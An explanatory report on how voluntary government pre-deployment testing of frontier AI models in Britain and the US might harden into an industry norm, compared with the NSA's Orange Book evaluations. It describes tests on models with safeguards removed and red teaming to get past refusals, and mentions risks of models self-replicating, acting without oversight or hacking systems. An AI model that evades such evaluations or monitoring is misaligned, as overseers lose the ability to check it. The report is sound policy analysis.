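# How voluntary government testing of AI models can become an industry norm: the comparison with cybersecurity standards

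## What does government testing of AI models involve, and what would make it a norm?

In government testing of AI models, a public body evaluates a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards, or directs others to do so. Testing focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. Much of it is pre-deployment testing, done before public release, while the developer can still change the product. In Britain and the United States, testing relies mostly on agreements that companies can legally decline. Several voluntary cybersecurity standards started on similar terms, and customers later came to ask for them routinely. Many people predict that customers will come to ask for AI testing too.

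### The testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, explained in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that he did so because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a model named Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

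The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By then its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

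The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, became involved in testing AI models through an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs a group of agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes the final decision. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that an NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

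### What an evaluator does with a model

A frontier model normally reaches the public inside a larger system. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, counts the user interface and the safety filters as parts of that system, and one model can be used in many systems with different risks. An evaluator who can only use the finished product cannot test the model without its filters. If a tester asks a chatbot for help in making a nerve agent and gets a refusal, the tester learns that the refusal works against that wording, but not whether the model could supply the chemistry. This matters because a cleverer prompt might get past the refusal, and a thief who stole the model could remove the protection.

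Evaluators want a version of the model with the safeguards removed. The AI Security Institute's 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls for access to a "Helpful Only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, alongside the version the developer plans to release. Having both lets a tester measure what the model can do separately from how well the safeguards restrain it. The paper also calls for testers to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material they choose. In the United States, according to NIST, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards removed.

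In 2024, the British institute had a broad list of concerns that covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, models' ability to act without human oversight, effects on people's beliefs and wellbeing, and the strength of safeguards. The American list is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the centre to focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

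The cheapest tests are automated. The model answers a large set of questions, and a second AI model marks the answers against a rubric written by human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal. In a typical one, the model must break into a dummy computer system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag", which makes scoring easy. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies, the most laborious tests, compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, to see whether the model changes what people can do.

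UK AISI arranged these methods in three tiers and moves to the next tier when the results of one are worrying. The automated tier takes a few days of testing, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The middle tier adds manual work and takes another week or two, and the deepest takes several weeks. Deadlines are a constant problem, so the institute writes and reviews its methods and a draft of the report before the model arrives. Under the American order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners". That is enough time for the first two tiers but tight for the third.

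A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure doesn't show that it is unable to, because the tester may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim it had found the most a determined user could get out of a model, and that the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. A later update, or a new tool such as web search, can also make the result out of date.

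The evaluator has little formal power over the developer. It can report its findings, hope for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and brief the rest of government. It can also publish, though techUK (2024), a British trade body, noted that UK AISI would release only selected results and keep its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and CAISI had stopped publishing its reports by late 2026. The June order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

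Some American testing may already be harsher and closer to regulation in practice than it is on paper. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names none of the models and gives no legal basis for these actions, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

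Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, because anyone can download and run them. NIST, for example, lists evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The number of government tests is therefore a poor measure of how willing companies are to be tested.

### The claim

In an alert to clients about the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote that voluntary frameworks that much of an industry joins "have a tendency to harden into de facto standards of care". It added that a company that stays out may face "informal pressure or reputational risk", especially once its peers have joined.

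Government testing could become a norm in at least two senses. The stronger is a legal standard of care, which is the level of caution that a court requires of a company before it will find that the company was not negligent. A developer that skipped government testing could then lose a lawsuit because of it. The weaker and more likely outcome is a de facto norm, a practice that no law requires but that companies are under informal pressure to follow, with some consequences if they refuse. A practice can become a de facto norm without ever becoming a legal standard.

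Another law firm, Skadden, predicts in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. That could come true even if the Ropes & Gray claim failed. If nobody felt pressure to volunteer and Congress then made testing compulsory, companies would be testing because of the statute, not because a voluntary custom had hardened into a norm.

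The alert gives thin evidence that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to harden. Its only example is a Californian scheme for certifying companies that sell AI to the state, which was only a few months old at the time. Judging how often frameworks harden also requires looking at the voluntary programmes that never hardened. A long list of signatories shows that a framework has broad participation, but not that it will harden.

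### Pledging, submitting and acting

News reports often run together three things a company might do: sign a pledge, submit a model, and act on the findings.

A pledge requires the least from a company and is the easiest to see. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Formal testing agreements are more specific, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that five American developers now have them with CAISI. But an agreement that allows testing does not show that a developer submitted any particular model.

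Submission is the first step at which the company gives something up. It hands over an unreleased product, perhaps without safeguards, and may have to delay the launch. There is fairly good evidence that companies submit models in Britain. A witness told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI already receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Outsiders know less about the United States, where the government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

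Testing is meant to lead developers to act on the findings, but whether they do is the hardest part of the process to observe. After reading the report, a developer might delay a release, strengthen a filter, or change nothing. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened unless the tester or the developer publishes both the finding and the response.

### How a norm grows

The standard account of how norms spread comes from the study of international politics. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm is more than a habit because people believe they ought to follow it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of that belief in what people say. For example, the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, which suggests there was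 a norm against mines, because without one it would not have needed to explain.

Their life cycle has three stages:

- Emergence. Committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states to adopt the practice.
- Cascade. Past a tipping point, other states follow quickly and with much less pressure at home. They want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves.
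- Internalisation. The practice becomes so ordinary that nobody debates it any more.

Women's suffrage spread much faster after it reached a tipping point. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely tip before about a third of states have adopted them. It also matters whether those states include the "critical" ones, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For the land-mine ban, these included France and Britain, which made the weapons. The ban spread even though the United States did not join.

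Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement stalled even though it had many of the same organisers as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. The article does not explain why norms tip or how to predict when they will. Later scholars have also questioned the final stage of the cascade. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) argues that norms remain open to dispute even then, which would mean that no practice is entirely safe from reversal.

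Applying the model to companies requires some care. There were about 60 states in 1930, but only a few companies develop frontier models, and a third of them might be three or four firms. If one of those firms withdrew, support could fall back below the tipping point. Companies also answer to customers and shareholders, so commercial pressure will supply some of the motivation that the model attributes to reputation among peers.

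### Four tests for a de facto norm

The life cycle describes a path without saying where on it a given practice stands. Four tests help with that.

1. Reluctant companies take part. A developer that always wanted outside testing would accept it with or without a norm. The telling case is one that objected or held out, and then joined.
2. Refusal carries a cost. The cost might be a lost contract, a dearer insurance policy or a bad week in the press. The land-mine example suggests a milder sign, which is that a company that declines feels obliged to explain why. If the whole cost is a private threat from a government agency, though, the practice is closer to unwritten regulation than to an industry norm.
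3. The practice survives a change of government or of incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic first made their agreements with the American testers in 2024, under President Biden, and the agreements continue under President Trump on renegotiated terms. That is a partial pass. A harder trial comes when testing would hold up a valuable launch and a rival has skipped it.
4. Conduct matches the promise. The company submits the models it said it would, early enough and with enough access for the test to mean something, and it responds to what the testers find.

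The fourth test goes beyond Finnemore and Sikkink's definition of a norm. They separate the existence of a norm from behaviour so that they can study how one affects the other. By their definition, companies could constantly break a norm without it ceasing to be one. But a practice that passed only the other three tests would be a mere formality to anyone who cares whether dangerous models get fixed.

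### Ten developers: a worked example

Even "most of the industry takes part" can mean several things. For example, an industry might have ten developers. Three large ones together hold 85% of the market and release six models each in a year. The other seven release one each, for a total of 25.

| Arrangement | Companies taking part | Releases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three large developers take part, and they submit everything | 3 of 10 (30%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
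| Only the seven small developers take part, and they submit everything | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| All ten take part, but each large developer submits only two of its six models | 10 of 10 (100%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The first arrangement covers the smallest share of companies, just under the one-third threshold, but the largest share of releases, and it includes the firms that are critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. The second could be reported as covering 70% of the industry, even though the products that most people use would go untested. The third looks like an established norm, but nearly half the models reach the public without a government test.

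Suppose that in the third arrangement the testers find serious weaknesses in five of the 13 models, and the developers fix two of the five before release. For that year, participation is 100%, coverage is 52%, and action on serious findings is 40%.

Releases also differ in how dangerous they are. One open-weight model from a small developer could matter more than a dozen minor updates from a large one, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. A better denominator might be the number of models that pass some threshold of capability. If eight of the 25 passed it, including the six that the large developers submitted, coverage of the models that matter most would be at least 75%. Nobody outside the American programme can calculate its coverage this way, because the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified.

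## What have AI companies agreed to let governments test since 2023?

Since July 2023, AI companies have made several promises about testing, most of them to the American or British government. Under the earliest promises, the companies and experts they chose did the testing. Companies made separate agreements with government testers in 2024 and 2026. The most recent promise, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, is again about company controls and private auditors. No public text or description of these promises mentions a penalty for a company that backs out.

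### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments by AI companies. The first is to red-team all major public releases within scope, both internally and externally. The risks to test for included bias, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, models copying themselves, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Each company could choose its own external testers, described as "independent domain experts", and none promised to hand a model to a public body. Governments come up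 mainly in the second commitment, in which companies agreed to share information on risks through a forum and engage with governments "as appropriate".

The scope was narrow, because the commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether the frontier stays fixed at July 2023, which would put nearly every leading model since then in scope, or moves as new models are released. If it moves, only a model more powerful than everything already on the market is in scope, and a company that merely catches up with its rivals has not committed to any red-teaming.

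The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The commitments included no procedure for leaving early and no body to hear complaints. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023) noted that they didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Eight more companies joined the White House accord in September 2023, bringing the total to fifteen. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several of the new companies mainly sold software or services built on AI, and a promise to red-team models beyond the frontier requires little of a company that doesn't plan to build one.

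### Bletchley, Seoul and British access

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports the outcome of a session on government testing held on November 2, 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Ten countries, including the United States, Japan and France, took part, along with the European Union and a group of companies. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

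Those present "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged that they have an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations take place, both before and after deployment. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from relying solely on companies to judge whether their models are safe.

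Two features of the statement limit what anyone can hold a company to. It is a chair's statement, the host's account of what the meeting concluded, and in it no particular company commits to submitting a particular model. It also gives each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies at the meeting were American, so that wording gave Britain little claim on their models. Another sentence preserves the right of governments to protect their citizens where a model is deployed, but it doesn't mention access.

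Press accounts disagree about how many companies promised access at Bletchley. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* says eight agreed to "deepen" access to future models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says four major developers agreed to pre-deployment testing. It cites Politico as reporting that three of the four had yet to provide it by late April 2024. The accounts may disagree because the official statement lists who attended but not who promised what.

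Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, as its contribution to the plan. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. The institute's access has always depended on developers' consent, and a developer that stopped supplying models would break no British law. By July 2026, according to the witness to Parliament, three of the largest developers were supplying their recent core models before deployment. Microsoft has also signed an agreement with the institute, alongside its American one, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

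The next summit, in Seoul, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, which is on paper the most demanding promise they have made. They also promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety. But the promise to hold back a risky model relies on the company's own assessment. A company could keep that promise without giving any government access to the model, and if it broke the promise, there might be no outside tester able to notice.

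### The American testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, made the first American agreements for government testing with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. Officials described them as "first-of-their-kind" in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the memorandums set up a framework for the government to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The two sides would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. These agreements were much more specific than Bletchley because they named the tester and the company, and what the company would hand over was a model.

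*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as "non-legally binding", so either company could have stopped sending models at any time. The word "major" is also open to interpretation, because a developer that releases many versions of a model has some leeway to call one of them minor.

The testing body changed its name and emphasis under President Trump, but its function changed less. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The heading of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main point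 of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment after release, and other research. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so the total rose to five developers. Meta and Amazon were not among them, although both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and attended the Bletchley session.

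NIST disclosed several things about how the arrangement works:

- CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations covers tests before and after release. NIST gave no breakdown by company, so it is not a count of models that developers volunteered before launch.
- Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments. This matters for subjects such as weapons design, where an evaluator may need secret knowledge to tell whether the model's answer is right.
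- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that dates from November 2024.
- CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain which terms changed.

The agreements let CAISI review a model but not veto its release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, although the reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public. NIST's announcement does not mention any consequence for a developer that withdraws.

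### Executive Order 14409

The White House was working on a second channel for testing at the same time. A draft order in May 2026 reportedly required a 90-day review of covered frontier models before release. According to press reports collected by the website Tech Jack Solutions, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for 14 days, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied President Trump directly before the White House pulled the draft. The White House confirmed neither story. If the reports are right, the industry went from facing a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary one of at most 30 days within weeks.

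President Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Section 3 sets up the testing arrangement. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to carry it out with other agencies.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
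2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
3. A developer with a model still under development can ask the government whether the model meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use apply to the government's access.
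5. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners. These get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order then rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although many reports describe it as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1, two months before the public. The order does not make clear when the period would start if the developer skipped the partner stage. The order's wording is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

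Early access for trusted partners is meant to give defenders a head start. A hospital or water company that gets early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws can patch its systems before attackers get the same tool. Another part of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. The arrangement therefore lets the government measure a model and also determines who may use it first.

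The order does not name CAISI. The NSA's director makes the central decision, and NIST's director has a consulting role through the commerce secretary. The order also doesn't specify how this channel fits with the CAISI agreements signed a month earlier. A developer could in principle send the same model through both.

The order does not require companies to take part and contains no penalties. It also gives companies that join little legal protection. Under its general provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose model leaked from a government computer would have to base its claim on something else, such as a nondisclosure agreement. The ban on licensing applies only to what section 3 authorises, so the government keeps any powers it already had, such as export controls.

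### The August framework

The order left the working details to a voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed that the framework was complete on August 3, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The next day, White House staff briefed invited companies on the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attending. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that Google also attended. Attending the briefing does not mean a company joined, and the White House has not published a list of companies that agreed to take part.

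The White House has not published the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people who were briefed.

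Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition is broader than the order's in one respect, because the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The classified threshold may supply the missing precision, but companies that haven't seen it can't plan around it.

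During the 30-day review, the framework would restrict which employees could access the model. The government would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of everyone who used it. These protections address an obvious worry for developers, since an unreleased model would be very valuable to a thief. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

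Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model resembles the one the public will use, so the test results are less likely to go out of date. But the developer then has less time to fix a serious problem, and more money depends on the launch date.

The framework doesn't cover open models and explicitly doesn't restrict them after release. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so only a test before release could stop a dangerous capability from spreading, and the framework doesn't provide for one. Mitchell reported that administration officials told companies the administration might add open models later. The exemption matters to Nvidia, which is a leading American developer of open-weight models as well as a chipmaker.

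Chinese developers are outside the arrangement for a more basic reason. The framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces," according to a person familiar with the discussions quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That remark is also the best public clue to what a company would lose by refusing, which is the government's goodwill. Goodwill matters more to companies that need more from Washington.

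The framework's secrecy drew criticism from left and right. On September 9, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release it. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security, but not its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the terms only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported similar worries among those labs. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework.

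The secrecy is a real obstacle to testing becoming a norm. Companies that aren't part of the agreements cannot copy a practice whose terms they haven't seen. Customers, insurers and reporters can't easily tell whether a company has followed the framework, so it is hard for them to reward or punish it accordingly.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

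The accord is about how companies check themselves. It has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
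- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

None of the accord's four layers involves giving a model to CAISI, the NSA or any other public body. The external auditor checks whether the company's controls are working, not what the model can do with its safeguards removed. A company could also submit every model to government testers without having a board committee.

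The industry wrote much of the accord's text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated a draft before a White House lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the accord. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

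Setting the accord beside the earlier arrangements shows how little the lists of names overlap.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | Bletchley testing session, 2023 | US testing agreement by May 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attended, did not sign |
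| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Attended, did not sign |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all four columns. Microsoft agreed to government testing but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it without having a testing agreement. The number of signatories is therefore not a reliable measure of how many companies let the government test their models.

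The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and its original text included no penalties or timeline. Trump told reporters it was morally binding. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

In October the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told AI labs to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

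On December 3, the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now representing xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, sets out the accord's first deadlines, which the White House published after the meeting. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also made a softer promise to "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

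The deadlines make it possible for the first time to identify a signatory that hasn't done something on time. But they are voluntary and mostly cover preparatory steps. The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

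## What happened when the US government first tested commercial products for security?

The NSA, whose director now decides which AI models count as covered frontier models, began testing commercial computer systems in the 1980s. Vendors volunteered their products, and the agency tested them for free. It graded each product against the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a 1983 document known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The main history of the programme is Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Lipner reviewed the criteria in draft and later ran secure software development at Microsoft.

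### Why the government turned to commercial products

In the late 1960s, military agencies began to use computers that served many people at once, and some of those people had no clearance for the secrets on the machine. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, flew mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted one computer to handle both kinds of mission. A panel of experts concluded that the technology of the time could not do this safely. The Defense Department then spent most of the 1970s paying contractors to develop secure operating systems, and several of the projects failed.

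Late in the decade Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, pushed for a different approach. The government would publish criteria, vendors would build products for the general market, and a government centre would evaluate them. Lipner writes that vendors found this "less unpopular" than building to government specifications. Walker considered putting the centre in NIST, but the department chose the NSA, where it opened in 1981. It later became the National Computer Security Center.

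### The ratings, from D to A1

The Orange Book has seven classes, and the main dividing line is between the C classes and the B classes. The C classes require discretionary access control, which lets the owner of a file decide who may read it. The B classes add mandatory access control, in which the system labels every file and enforces the labels regardless of what the owner wants. Under mandatory control, an officer could not, even deliberately, copy a Top Secret file to a place where a colleague with only Secret clearance could read it.

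The descriptions below follow the summary in the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998), which came from the NSA office that did the testing. The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it requires | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that fail to reach a higher class | – |
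| C1 | Users can protect their own files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of each user's security-relevant actions | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy, a carefully structured design, and attention to hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A tamperproof security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
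| A1 | The same features as B3, plus mathematical proof that the design meets the policy | 4 |

Each class bundles security features with assurance, or evidence that the features work. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991), a chapter of the report *Computers at Risk*, describes the trade-off. A short list of ratings was easy for buyers to put in a contract and gave vendors a few clear targets, but vendors got no credit for anything the ratings didn't cover. The criteria dealt mostly with keeping secrets, while many commercial customers cared more about preventing improper changes to their records. A system designed for that might not have earned a rating.

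### How an evaluation ran

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988), a guide for vendors, describes the process.

1. The vendor declared any foreign interests and sent in a proposal covering its finances, its market and the product. The centre decided whether to accept it, partly on the product's usefulness to the government and partly on whether it had staff free.
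2. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding. The vendor promised the information that evaluators would need, and the NSA promised to protect trade secrets.
3. Evaluators studied the design, mostly on paper, and gave the product a provisional rating.
4. In the formal evaluation they analysed the hardware, software and manuals and ran their own tests, which in some cases included attempts to break in. The vendor had to freeze the release under test.
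5. The centre published a report and entered the final rating on its Evaluated Products List, which vendors could use in their advertising.

The guide warned buyers that testing could not guarantee that a product had no flaws, and that a rating was not an endorsement. A rating also applied only to the exact combination of hardware and software the centre had examined.

Taking part was voluntary for vendors, but the NSA could turn them away. Its later *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures* required a vendor to be an American company with sound finances and a product with good market potential. According to the 1998 FAQ, a law barred the programme from directly evaluating products that were not intended to protect classified information. The Defense Department had hoped the ratings would change the whole computer market, but by then the testers could officially serve only a small part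 of it.

By 1998 an evaluation at class C2 or B1 took about a year, and the higher classes took longer. That year began only after a readiness review, in which about five evaluators spent seven to ten days with the product, usually at the vendor's site. Earlier evaluations had taken longer because vendors were still fixing their documents and tests during the evaluation.

The test was free, but according to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, the vendor paid for staff travel, training the evaluators, its developers' time answering questions, and any work needed to bring the product up to the class. That work could be enormous. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, a talk on lessons from the programme, reports that the secure core of LOCK, a system built to A1 standards, took 211,000 hours of labour, or roughly a hundred people working for a year. An email filter built on LOCK went into use at military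 command centres, but it never finished its A1 evaluation.

### Why vendors came, and why most stopped low

Vendors took part mainly because they expected a market for rated products. Many of their security staff had spent years in meetings with the government's experts, and some had helped shape the criteria. The centre planned for vendors to get their existing products rated at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then move to the higher classes as customers asked for more. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". According to Lipner, many vendors also believed in this progression.

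An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframes, as an example of C2. But when RACF finished its evaluation in 1984, it received only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow the system too much. A competing product that did clear the leftover data received C2.

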